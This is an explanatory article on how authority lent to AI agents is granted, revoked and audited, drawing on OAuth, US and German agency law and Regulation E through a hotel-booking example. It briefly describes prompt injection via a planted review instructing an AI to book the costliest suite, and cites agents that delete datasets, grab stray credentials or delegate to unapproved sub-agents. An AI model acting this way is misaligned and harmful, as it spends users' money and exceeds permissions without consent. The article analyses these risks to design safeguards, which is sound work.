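# Revoking and auditing authority delegated to AI agents

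## Lending authority to an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and take actions, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. When an agent reads someone's mail, signs in to a website for them or books them a room, it uses authority that the person has lent it. Revoking that authority means withdrawing it before it expires. Auditing it means using records to work out afterwards who permitted what and who did it. Both practices are old in law and computing, but consumer software that spends its users' money while they do other things is newer and has spread quickly.

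Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them use it daily, mostly for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200. However, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that just over 3 million people prompt Muse at least once a week, based on internal company data that a journalist saw, dating from some weeks after the launch. OpenAI's rival product, Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. It required a $100-a-month plan until 2 December, when OpenAI opened it to subscribers who pay $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

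Before these launches, such use was still rare among the general public. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 7,675 American adults in which 8% used agentic AI and 40% would hand over at least one everyday task. The 40% figure is weak evidence because it counts anyone who ticked at least one item on a list, no item was chosen by more than about 12% of respondents, and the public relations firm behind the survey sells help with getting brands noticed by AI.

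### Principal, agent and third party

Suppose that Maya is planning a trip and wants a travel agent program to book her a hotel. Maya is the principal, the person on whose behalf the AI agent acts. The hotel is a third party: a service, business or other agent that has to decide whether to accept what the AI agent does. So is the company that runs her online calendar, because the program needs to write the dates there. (Technical standards often use "third party" for the outside application that wants access, which is nearly the reverse.)

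*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates three easily confused parts of the third party's decision. Authentication confirms who or what an entity is. Authorization determines what that entity may do. Auditability lets everyone involved inspect the claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them. A hotel can be certain which program is calling without knowing whether Maya let it spend €600. If the hotel knows both in June but keeps no record, it may be unable to show either in September.

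### Why a shared password is impersonation

The quickest way for Maya to lend her authority to an agent is to give it her password or let it drive a browser in which she has already logged in. Both are impersonation, because the agent acts with the credentials of its principal, Maya, and the third party sees only her. Delegation means lending limited authority to an agent that remains identifiable as separate from the principal. South and colleagues argue that under delegation, a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given the permission the action needs, none of which a correct password establishes.

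Much of what a principal loses by lending authority was clear long before AI agents. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems that arise when people give their passwords to outside applications. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than its task requires, and the owner cannot limit that access to part of the account or to a period of time. The owner can cut off one application only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. Anyone who breaks into any one of the applications gets the password and everything it protects.

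In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo observe that people now commonly give their credentials to AI agents, and that a service may then struggle to tell the agent from the human. The problem is most serious where a business depends on non-repudiation, meaning that a party to a transaction cannot credibly deny it later. They give finance and health records as examples. Both the service and the user can be harmed. If Maya says that she never ordered a room, the hotel's only evidence is a login that looks like hers, and if the agent did exceed her instructions, that same login is evidence against her.

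Services usually put their permission checks for software in an API, the interface through which programs communicate. An AI agent that clicks through the ordinary web pages in a logged-in browser bypasses those checks entirely. South (2025) points out this further drawback in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity.

Current products mix credential sharing with lending limited power. With the user's approval in ChatGPT, Dots can sign in to websites using logins from a password manager, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*, but nothing in the login shows the website that software is using it. For payments, the payment network issues a substitute credential, so neither the merchant nor the Dot gets the real card number, and the user confirms the item, total and card for each purchase with a face scan or fingerprint,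 according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款*, 2026). This is much closer to lending a limited power. Fisher and Galluzzo expect credential sharing to keep spreading among consumers until the secure method is also easy.

### One OAuth authorization, step by step

OAuth lets a person allow one program to use her account at another service without giving that program her password. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service its own credential.

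The standard has four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here Maya. The client is the program requesting access, here the travel agent program. The resource server holds the data or service and answers requests for it, as Maya's calendar provider does. The authorization server obtains Maya's decision, records the grant (the permission from which all the program's tokens will come) and issues those tokens. One authorization server may serve several resource servers. For simplicity, this example assumes that the hotel and the calendar provider accept tokens from the same one, though this is seldom the case in real travel bookings.

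On 1 June, then, the following happens.

1. The program sends Maya's browser to the authorization server. The request carries the program's identifier, the scope it wants (the actions and resources that the permission would cover) and the web address to which the browser should return.
2. Maya logs in, and the server shows her a consent screen with the program's name and its request. She can approve or refuse. The program never sees her password, because she types it only here.
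3. She approves, and the server sends her browser back to the program with an authorization code. The code opens nothing by itself. The program may use it only once, and Hardt recommends that it last ten minutes at most.
4. The program sends the code directly to the authorization server, outside the browser, and authenticates itself as it does so.
5. The server checks that the code is valid, that it belongs to this program and that the return address matches. It then issues an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.
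6. The program presents the access token with each request to the calendar provider, which checks the token and either serves the request or turns it down.

Sending a code first keeps the access token out of the browser, where other software might read it, and lets the server authenticate the program before issuing the token.

Hardt does not specify how the third party carries out the check in the last step. The token may be a reference used to look up the details of the permission, or it may contain those details, with a digital signature to show that they are genuine.

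An access token is usually short-lived; the standard's sample response sets its lifetime to 3,600 seconds (one hour). When it expires, the calendar provider returns an error, and the program sends its refresh token to the authorization server, which issues a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. The program sends the refresh token only to that server, never to the calendar provider or the hotel. Maya's half-minute decision on 1 June can let the program keep getting new access tokens for weeks without her involvement, until the grant expires or she revokes it.

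### What changes when the client is an AI agent

None of those steps depends on what kind of program the client is. South and colleagues think people can delegate authority to an AI agent much as they already connect a calendar app, but with more care. South's later paper for the OpenID Foundation says that OAuth works well for AI agents within one organization's systems, or when a consumer is present and connecting her own accounts. It says OAuth may fall short when agents work across organizations, unattended, or for several people at once.

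Part of the difficulty is that an AI agent chooses its own actions. When a person presses a button in ordinary software, the press is a fairly clear record of what she wanted. An AI agent may instead get a forwarded email thread, or a photographed invoice with a spoken instruction, and have to infer both the task and how much authority came with it, then decide how to do the task. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents can try several paths to a goal, use unexpected tools or data, and delete entire datasets in the process. Even an agent with tight limits may come across stray credentials and use them to gain more access. Ordinary failures are common too. 凤凰网 cites ShellBench, a benchmark that draws on more than ten million anonymized real interactions, on which the most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed over a third of the time. A token doesn't prevent such failures, because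 one that lets an agent write to Maya's calendar also lets it write the wrong dates.

An AI agent can also be misled by what it reads. A language model takes in its user's request and the contents of a web page as the same kind of text, so it may follow a sentence planted in a hotel review that instructs any AI reader to book the most expensive suite. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and South and colleagues listed it among the weaknesses of AI agents in January 2025. OAuth's checks can all succeed during such an attack, because the program is the right one and its token is genuine, even though the instruction came from a stranger. For this reason among others, South and colleagues advise against typing card details into the prompt and asking the agent to keep to a budget. They prefer to have a booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit, which holds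 even if the model has been misled.

Agents may also act while the principal is absent. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes agents that keep working after the user has closed the app. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include watching for apartments that fit a budget, and noticing that a television bought weeks ago has dropped in price and starting a refund request once the user approves. Jobs like these last longer than any one access token, so the agent has to keep renewing its access. Asking the principal before each step is the obvious safeguard, but people tire of being asked, and an approval given just to stop the requests is poor evidence of consent. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply. Fisher and Galluzzo compare the likely result to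 a known attack in which an intruder sends login prompts to someone's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop.

An AI agent may also pass part of its task to a sub-agent, which may pass part of that to another. South is concerned that such chains form without any clear mechanism for narrowing the authority at each handover. The consent screen Maya saw named one program, and it could hardly have named a sub-agent that the program would pick nine days later.

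### Maya's booking

Here is the whole of Maya's case, with the times on which it turns.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Maya lets the travel agent program write to her calendar and spend up to €600 on one hotel, until 30 June |
| 10 June, 09:30 | The program obtains an access token that lasts 60 minutes |
| 10 June, 09:40 | The program hands the booking to a sub-agent |
| 10 June, 10:00 | Maya withdraws her permission |
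| 10 June, 10:12 | The hotel receives an order |
| 10 June, 10:30 | The access token expires |
| 30 June | The grant would have ended by itself |

The order arrives twelve minutes after Maya changed her mind and eighteen minutes before the token expires. This can happen even if nobody was careless or dishonest.

She permitted the program to spend "up to €600 on one hotel" without specifying whether the local tourist tax counted towards the €600 or whether the program could let somebody else do the booking. Her permission most naturally ended at 10:00, but one could also argue that it ended when the sub-agent heard of the withdrawal, when the hotel did, or at 10:30, when the credential stopped working. The authorization server recorded the withdrawal at 10:00, but the hotel, which was about to hold a room and charge for it, would have learned of it only by asking or being told. The hotel may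 also have been unable to tell that the order came from a sub-agent.

Finally, when the bill arrives, Maya needs to show that she withdrew the authority at 10:00, and the hotel needs to show that the authority behind the order it accepted at 10:12 still appeared valid. Only the program and the sub-agent have an account of their exchange at 09:40.

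## How powers of attorney end and who may rely on them

A power of attorney is a document that lets one person, the attorney, act for the person who signs it, the principal. The attorney need not be a lawyer. A principal who withdraws the power may fail to tell everyone who might see the document. Maya had a similar problem when she withdrew her permission at 10:00 and the hotel received an order in her name at 10:12. When an attorney uses a power that has already ended, the law usually favors an outsider who honestly relied on it over the principal who withdrew it.

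The main American text is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). Its author, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), writes statutes for state legislatures to adopt. Utah, for example, has enacted the Act's central rule on powers that have ended almost word for word. The drafters call the attorney an "agent" because they worried the public would mistake an "attorney in fact" for a lawyer.

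### Granting and limiting a power

Under the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, the principal must sign the power of attorney, or have someone else sign it in the principal's presence, and the signature can be electronic. The power is valid without a notary, but a signature that the principal acknowledges before one is presumed genuine. Some protections for third parties cover only acknowledged powers. The power takes effect immediately unless it specifies a later date or event. In most cases a photocopy or emailed copy is as valid as the original.

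A power of attorney can cover nearly all of a person's property or a single errand. The attorney must act only within the scope the document grants, act in good faith, and follow the principal's reasonable expectations if the attorney knows them, or the principal's best interest if not. The document cannot waive these duties. Some acts are so risky for the principal that general words never cover them, and the principal must grant them expressly. These include making gifts, changing who inherits under a trust or a survivorship arrangement, and delegating the attorney's authority to someone else. Maya's consent screen did not mention sub-agents, so under this rule the program had no authority to use one.

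### How a power ends

Under section 110 of the Act, a power of attorney ends when the principal revokes it or dies, when its purpose is accomplished, or on its stated end date. It also ends if the attorney dies, loses capacity or resigns, unless the document names a successor. If the attorney is the principal's spouse, the attorney's authority normally ends as soon as either of them files for divorce.

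The Act defines incapacity as an inability to manage property or business affairs because the person is impaired, missing, detained, or abroad and unable to return. A power that survives the principal's incapacity is "durable". Under the older uniform act, a power was durable only if it said so. A power signed under the Act is durable unless it expressly provides otherwise, because the 2006 drafters assumed that most people want their attorney to keep acting and spare them a court-appointed guardian.

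A power of attorney with no end date remains valid however long ago the principal signed it. A newer power revokes an older one only if it does so expressly. The drafters had in mind someone who gives one attorney broad authority over her property and later lets another sign the papers for a single house sale. By the same reasoning, if Maya had let a second travel program look for hotels on 5 June, the first program would have kept its authority.

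If Maya had done nothing, the booking part of her grant would arguably have ended before 30 June, as soon as the program booked one hotel, because its purpose would have been accomplished. A 60-minute token does not automatically expire when the booking is made.

### Reliance without knowledge

The central rule, in section 110(d), is that ending a power has no effect on the attorney, or on anyone else, who acts under it in good faith and without actual knowledge that it has ended. Their acts still bind the principal and, after her death, her heirs. "Good faith" means honesty in fact, so a careless but honest third party is still protected.

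The rule applies separately to each person. In a comment on this section, the drafters of the Act give the example of a principal who has died. If the attorney does not know of the death and acts in good faith, the attorney's act binds the heirs. If the attorney knows but the third party does not, the act still binds the heirs, because the third party's ignorance protects the third party. The attorney's bad faith is then a matter between the attorney and the heirs.

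Section 119 gives third parties broader protection when the principal acknowledged the power before a notary. A third party who accepts such a power in good faith may assume that it is genuine and still in force, and that the attorney is staying within its limits. If the signature is forged, or the attorney spends more than the principal allowed, the principal generally bears the risk. Section 110(d) has no notary requirement, but it covers only powers that have ended. The Act therefore protects a hotel that accepts an unacknowledged power without knowing that the principal has revoked it, but not a hotel that lets an attorney with a €600 limit book a €900 suite.

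This rule is hard on principals, and the drafters chose it because third parties were turning attorneys away. Whitton (2007), the law professor who served as the Act's reporter, argued that a power is only as effective as other people's willingness to accept it. In a national survey with 371 responses, mostly from lawyers who handle wills and the affairs of older clients, 63% reported occasional difficulty getting powers accepted and another 17% reported frequent difficulty. The survey dates from 2002 and recorded impressions rather than counting refusals, but it explains the bargain NCCUSL describes in the Act's prefatory note, under which third parties have to accept powers but need not investigate the attorney.

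Under section 119(f), which was written for banks, an organization lacks actual knowledge of a fact if the employee handling the transaction does not know it, even if a colleague has a letter of revocation on file. A hotel's automated booking system has no such employee. If one of the hotel's computers had received notice of Maya's withdrawal at 10:05 and another had taken the order at 10:12, it is unclear whether the hotel would have had actual knowledge of the withdrawal.

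### Apparent authority, and the paper that must come back

Much authority is never written into a formal power of attorney. In those cases, American courts often turn to the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. It distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. A representative has actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has conveyed to them, that the principal wants them to act. They have apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes the representative is authorized and that belief is traceable to something the principal did.

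Revocation ends actual authority once the representative has notice of it, but under section 3.11, apparent authority continues until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the representative has actual authority. Suppose a restaurant dismisses its buyer on Monday, and on Tuesday she orders wine from a merchant who has supplied the restaurant through her for years. The restaurant will probably have to pay, because it presented her as its buyer and never told the merchant that she had left.

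German law reaches a similar result by tying the authority to the document. Under section 172 of the code, as translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, if a principal gives the attorney a letter of authorization and the attorney shows it to a third party, the authority remains effective until the attorney returns the letter or the principal has it declared invalid. Section 175 requires the attorney to return the letter once the authority has ended, and the attorney may not keep it as security for unpaid fees. A principal who cannot recover the letter can cancel it by public notice, but the cancellation takes effect only a month after the notice last appears in the official newspapers. If the principal told the third party about the authority directly, it lasts until the principal tells the third party it has ended.

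Returning a letter of attorney works because the attorney can no longer show it to anyone. An access token is a string of characters, so a program can send it back and still keep a copy. The closest equivalent to recovering the letter is making services refuse the token, which is a technical problem.

These rules differ most in how much care they require of the third party. Under the Uniform Act, the third party loses protection only if they actually knew that the authority had ended. Under section 173 of the German code, they also lose it if they ought to have known. The Restatement's test of reasonable belief is closer to the German rule. The difference matters much more when a third party can check a power in a fraction of a second than when the only way to check is to telephone an elderly principal.

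England and Wales have a partial version of such a check. A lasting power of attorney, the local form of durable power, can be used only after a government office, the Office of the Public Guardian, has registered it. The principal or the attorney can then create an access code online and give it to a bank, which enters it on a government website to see who the attorneys are and whether the power is valid. A bank that had the code but did not use it would struggle to argue that it could not have known about a cancellation on the register. But the register shows a revocation only after it has been entered, so it does not protect a principal who has told only the attorney about the revocation.

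### When a third party must accept a power

Section 120 of the American Act limits when someone may refuse a power of attorney. Under the broader of the two versions that the Act offers to legislatures, someone who is shown an acknowledged power has seven business days to accept it or to ask for a translation, a lawyer's opinion on a point of law, or the attorney's certification of the facts under penalty of perjury. After receiving what they asked for, they have five more business days to accept. They may not insist on their own form. If they refuse without a good reason, a court can order them to accept the power and to pay the legal costs.

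A third party has good reason to refuse if it knows that the power has ended, if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or does not cover the act, or if it has reported a suspicion that the attorney is abusing the principal. It may also refuse if it would not have been obliged to deal with the principal directly. So a hotel that was free to turn Maya away could also turn away her attorney, even one with a notarized power. Section 120 does not oblige the hotel to deal with an AI agent.

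The Act's generous reliance rule is harder to justify for AI agents. The drafters excused third parties from investigating powers of attorney because the Act also required third parties to accept them. A hotel can refuse any AI agent and can easily check a token's status, so it has less need for the same protection.

### What the attorney must record, and who may see it

Unless the document says otherwise, an attorney must keep a record of all receipts, payments and transactions made for the principal, but need not send out regular accounts. Under section 114(h) of the Act, the principal can demand the record, as can a guardian, conservator or other fiduciary acting for her, a government agency with authority to protect her welfare, or a court. After her death, her personal representative or successor can demand it. Within 30 days of a demand, the attorney must either comply or explain in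 writing why more time is needed, and then comply within another 30 days.

The list leaves out the principal's children, her spouse and the third party. The drafters kept it short to protect her financial privacy, since someone who can still manage her affairs should decide who sees them. To compensate, they let many more people ask a court to review the attorney's conduct, including the principal's spouse, parents and descendants, her caregiver, and anyone asked to accept the power. In a dispute over an attorney's booking, the hotel could not demand the attorney's records, but it could ask a judge to interpret the power. If Maya objected, the judge would have to dismiss the petition unless she lacked the capacity to revoke the power.

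An attorney's record is essentially a set of accounts. It shows that €540 went to a hotel on 10 June, but not what the attorney had read or been told beforehand. That may be enough for a human attorney, whom a court can question under oath. More of the explanation for an AI agent's actions has to come from its technical records.

### Why an AI agent is not an attorney

An AI agent cannot hold a power of attorney. Under the Act, an attorney must be a "person", which means an individual, a company, a public body or another legal entity. The American Law Institute likewise defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, in which the representative owes the principal loyalty and accepts her control. Software can follow instructions, but it cannot owe anyone a legal duty and has no money to compensate anyone for a breach.

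The law already allows people to act through representatives who cannot fully answer for their mistakes. Under the German code that LawEuro translates, an attorney with limited capacity to contract, such as a teenager, can bind the principal. If the teenager turns out to have had no authority, he normally owes the third party nothing, unless his legal guardian had agreed to his acting. But a teenager is a person whom a court can question and whose promise has some legal weight. An AI agent's certification "under penalty of perjury" would be worthless, because nobody could prosecute the agent for lying.

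A person or company must therefore be responsible for what the software does, and the two main candidates are Maya and the company that runs it. The program may simply be Maya's tool, in which case its messages are hers. Alternatively, the company may be her representative and use the software to do the job. The second reading fits the Uniform Act surprisingly well. A company can be an attorney. Any record that grants authority to act in the principal's place can be a power of attorney, whatever its title, and a click can be a signature if the person means it as one. A company also accepts the role by starting to perform it, unless the document sets another method. Maya's approval on 1 June might therefore make the company her attorney, although its terms of service may well deny this and a court would not have to treat a calendar permission as a power of attorney.

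American law on electronic contracts better fits the view that an AI agent is a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) uses the term "electronic agent" for automated means of doing business. Under *Section 14*, Massachusetts's version of the relevant provision, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did, and an electronic agent can also contract with a human. A third rule, in Maine's version, leaves the contract's terms to the law that would ordinarily govern them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI purchasing agents can probably make binding transactions for their users, because the definition of an electronic agent is broad and covers much older kinds of automation.

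Section 14 rules out one argument Maya might make, that the order was void because no human looked at it. The section governs how contracts form and has no rule for a principal who had already withdrawn her permission.

South and colleagues are uncertain how agency law will adapt, since intent, consent and visible authority are difficult to apply to autonomous systems. They cite a dispute in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its own service. The case is good evidence that a business cannot deny responsibility for software it offers to the public, but weaker evidence about Maya's responsibility, since she is a consumer who used somebody else's software and had tried to stop it.

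The same researchers propose that third parties verify a delegation cryptographically, so they would rely less on appearances. This helps when authority is forged or invented, but it could make Maya's position worse when she has withdrawn authority. At 10:12 the sub-agent may present a genuine, unexpired token that traces back to her own consent. A hotel that has verified the token can more plausibly claim that it reasonably believed the sub-agent had authority than one that relied on a friendly email. In such cases, verification protects the principal only if it also confirms that the permission is still in force.

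*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) models an AI agent's authority on delegation in contract law, where one party transfers to another a duty owed to a third. The aim is a rule that a computer can evaluate at each request, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds", and the model is useful for that purpose. But it is a poor legal analogy for Maya's case. She had no duty to book a room, so she had none to transfer, and the program cannot take on a duty that anyone could enforce against it. She lent the program a power to bind her, which is the subject of agency law.

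### Who pays for the order at 10:12

If the hotel had no notice of the withdrawal, Maya will probably have to honor the booking or pay its cancellation charge. She may then be able to recover the money from the company that runs the program, depending largely on what the company knew. This argument by analogy treats the company as her attorney and applies the Uniform Act, leaving aside which country's law governs the booking.

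| Who knew of the withdrawal by 10:12 | Does Maya owe the hotel? | Can she recover from the company for acting after 10:00? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the company nor the hotel | Yes | Probably not |
| Only the company | Yes | Probably, for what the booking cost her |
| The hotel, whether or not the company knew | No | Only for any loss that remains |

Maya told the authorization server that she was revoking the company's authority, but she didn't tell the company or the hotel. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a revocation takes effect when the representative, here the company, has notice of it. The company may therefore have kept its actual authority for some minutes after Maya thought she had ended it. Whether the server's record counts as notice to the company would depend on their arrangement. If the company had agreed to treat the server as the place where users withdraw permission,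 Maya could reasonably argue that notice to the server was notice to the company.

She has a second argument against the company that does not depend on the withdrawal. At 09:40, while her permission was still in force, the program handed the booking to a sub-agent, which she had never expressly allowed. If another company runs the sub-agent, the first company probably exceeded its authority twenty minutes before she revoked it. Section 110(d) would not be a defense, because it protects only against the ending of authority. Under the Restatement, whoever appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Under the Act, by contrast, attorneys who had permission to delegate avoid liability if they chose and monitored the other person with care.

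The unauthorized handover helps Maya less against the hotel. Section 119 protects third parties when an attorney exceeds a power, but the hotel cannot use it because no notary was involved on 1 June. The hotel would instead argue apparent authority, on the ground that Maya's own approval produced the token it was shown. That argument is good if the token looked like the program's, but weaker if the token openly named an unfamiliar sub-agent, because the hotel then had a reason to ask about its authority.

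Maya's position changes if the program was only her tool. The hotel would say that a message from her software is a message from her. She could answer that she had already switched the software off at the place provided for doing so. The Restatement's rule on estoppel, which stops people from denying an appearance they helped to create, gives her some support. Under that rule, a person is liable to someone who justifiably relied on the appearance if she carelessly caused it, or if she knew of it and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. Pressing "withdraw" twelve minutes earlier looks like a reasonable step, unless she knew that the hotel was about to receive an order and could have warned the hotel.

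A German court would first have to decide whether a token can serve as a letter of authorization, which the text of section 172 leaves open. If it can, the hotel may rely on it unless it ought to have known of the withdrawal, and Maya's best argument is that the hotel could easily have checked. If the hotel loses that argument, it can turn to whoever contracted without authority, and the natural defendant is the company, since the software cannot pay. Under section 179 in LawEuro's translation of the code, a person who contracts for someone else without authority must either perform the contract or pay damages, as the other side chooses, if the supposed principal refuses to approve it. A person who did not know they lacked authority owes only what the other side lost by relying on that authority.

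### The bank's rule

The payment is a separate matter from the booking. Suppose that Maya has an American bank account and the program paid by debit card. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits her losses from "unauthorized" transfers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines these as transfers that someone else started without actual authority and from which she got no benefit. If she gave a person her card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until she tells the bank that they may no longer make them.

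Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, if someone such as a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is "fully liable" until she notifies the bank. Maya withdrew her permission at the authorization server. Unless the bank had also been notified by 10:12, she would probably be liable for the transfer, even if she had a perfect record of withdrawing permission.

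Regulation E was not written for AI agents, and its definitions leave gaps. A "person" is a human being or an organization, so either the company or Maya herself must have started the transfer. If Maya did, the transfer was never unauthorized. The means of access must also be something the consumer could use to make transfers. A debit card number qualifies, but a substitute credential that only the AI agent can use may not, in which case the exception for access she handed over might not apply. Even after she has told the bank, the bank could argue that she benefited from the transfer because she got a hotel room.

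CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, however, treat a transfer as unauthorized if a thief tricked the consumer into revealing her login, or hacked a merchant with whom she had shared her details. Prompt injection falls between these examples and the dishonest relative. A stranger's planted text caused the payment, but Maya had given access to the software that made it. The bureau's examples do not settle that case, but the FAQs do establish that a consumer's carelessness cannot increase her liability for an unauthorized transfer, and that no contract can waive her rights under the statute. That rule on contracts would cover the AI company's terms of service.

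A bank can hold a consumer liable for an unauthorized transfer only if it has first given her a summary of her liability, the telephone number and address of whom to notify, and its business days, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains. If the "withdraw" button in an AI agent's app does not notify the bank, the user has to do so herself, and she may not know that.

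### If Maya dies or loses capacity

Suppose instead that Maya dies on the night of 9 June, and the program books the hotel the next morning. Her death ends the authority, but by analogy with section 110(d) the booking binds her estate if the hotel acted in good faith and did not know she had died. The same rule applies to a human attorney, but the risk is larger with an AI agent. Most attorneys, according to the Act's drafters, are members of the principal's family, and they tend to learn of a death quickly. With an AI agent, somebody has to tell the service that runs it, and the family may not know that the agent exists. Maya's end date of 30 June would limit the damage, but a standing instruction to watch for bargains and buy them might have no end date.

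Under the Act, a power of attorney continues by default after the principal loses capacity, but an AI agent's authority should lapse when the service learns of the incapacity. The Act's default makes sense for a human attorney because a person with judgment, legal duties and something to lose takes over decisions that the principal can no longer make. An AI agent with permission to book a hotel lacks all three. If Maya lost capacity, she could no longer notice its mistakes or withdraw her permission, and a trip she planned in good health might no longer suit her. Its authority should continue only if she had chosen that for a particular job, such as paying the electricity bill, and named a person to supervise it.

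The service would need some way to learn that the principal has lost capacity, and guessing from silence or odd messages would be a poor method. When a power of attorney takes effect on the principal's incapacity, the Act requires a written determination from someone the principal has named or, failing that, from a physician or psychologist if the cause is an impairment. An AI service could accept the same document when a relative submits it. Similarly, under the American Law Institute's rule, incapacity ends a representative's authority only when the representative has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable.

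Stopping everything at once could also do harm, because the agent may have paid a deposit or be halfway through claiming a refund. It would be better for the agent to make no new commitments and to show the unfinished ones to whoever now looks after Maya's affairs, whether a guardian, the holder of a durable power or, after her death, her personal representative. These are largely the same people who could demand a human attorney's records. The Act allows 30 days to produce those records, which would be too long for an agent's commitments, since a hotel's free cancellation period may end in two days.

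## Setting limits on what an agent may do

The software that checks an order in a few milliseconds can only compare it with limits already written in a form it can process. It can't ask Maya what she meant by "up to €600 on one hotel", as a judge could. Researchers are looking for ways to turn a person's permission into such limits without losing what the person wanted or asking them about every step.

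### What a scope leaves out

An OAuth scope is usually a short label defined by the service, such as `files.read`. If a program's token carries that label, the service lets the program read files. The label doesn't specify why the program may read them, which documents it needs, how many times it may open them, who may receive the contents, or when the task is over. Suppose Maya lets an agent read her files to find her passport number for a hotel form. The same token also lets the agent open her tax returns, and may still do so after the agent has filled in the form.

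An agent can be allowed to read a document without being allowed to send it to anyone, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in a survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. A file service that checks only `files.read` cannot enforce this distinction, because the agent would send the document through another service, such as email.

Scopes for actions have a similar gap. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask her whether the agent may make transfers, but that scope doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. More detailed scopes, such as one for transfers of up to $500, help only a little, because the bank would need a separate scope for every useful combination of amount, recipient and account.

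### Maya's permission as a structured request

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth published as RFC 9396, allows a program to send structured data instead of a bare label. Maya's travel program could send something like this on 1 June (the field names are only illustrative):

```json
[
  {
    "type": "hotel_booking",
    "payee_type": "hotel",
    "max_total": { "amount": "600.00", "currency": "EUR" },
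    "tourist_tax_included": true,
    "max_bookings": 1,
    "valid_until": "2026-06-30"
  },
  {
    "type": "calendar",
    "actions": ["write"],
    "valid_until": "2026-06-30"
  }
]
```

The authorization server can show Maya these limits on the consent screen and attach them to the tokens it issues. The hotel's software can then reject an order for €640.

The written permission counts tourist tax towards the €600, which Maya's own words left unclear. Somebody also has to keep track of what the program has booked, because a hotel can't see whether it has already booked a room elsewhere. The request doesn't mention Maya's dates or destination, so it would permit a €590 room in the wrong town. She could easily add both, but "somewhere quiet" would be much harder to express.

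Sharma and colleagues object to this extension because each call still needs its own permission, so the user ends up confirming every step, and because some values are unknown in advance. For example, "a quarter of my Citi balance" becomes a number only when the agent looks it up. These objections are strong for long tasks that involve several services, but weaker for Maya's booking, which has one important order and a ceiling she knew from the start. They also warn that a spending cap of $500 does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100, which does apply to Maya's booking.

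In their alternative, called PAuth, the user's instruction serves as the permission. Each service receives the instruction and uses its own language model to work out which call to expect. If the user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi balance to Citi from her Chase account, Chase expects a single transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance Citi reports. Citi signs that balance so the agent cannot alter it on the way. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but checks with the user before making one of $101.

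In tests covering banking, travel, shopping and office work, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that the researchers had tampered with. But they assumed that the user's instruction was unambiguous and that every service could run a language model that translated it correctly. Maya deliberately lets the program choose the hotel, so a service could check the price but not the choice.

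### Limits on tasks and limits on resources

South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which specifies the actions an agent may perform (such as "book one hotel"), from resource scoping, which specifies the information and tools it may use or change (such as "this calendar and no other"). They recommend starting with resources. A service can list its folders, databases and accounts, and ordinary software can enforce a rule about each one, but "plan my trip" is difficult to break down into a list of permitted operations. Resource limits also hold under prompt injection, since a program with no access to Maya's work calendar cannot delete her meetings.

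Resource limits are still coarse, because an agent confined to one calendar can do a great deal of damage there. Agents also choose how to reach a goal, and different methods need different permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant preparing a report from confidential records can process them locally or send them to an outside service, which discloses them to another company. Whoever grants permission at the start may not anticipate that choice. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system should decide whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it.

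### Turning a sentence into a policy

Few people will write structured rules by hand. South and colleagues propose three steps:

1. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language. In their example, an agent may read and write in the "projectAlpha" folders but must stay out of the financial ones.
2. A language model translates the instruction into a formal policy, which lists the permitted folders and denies access to "financials2023".
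3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

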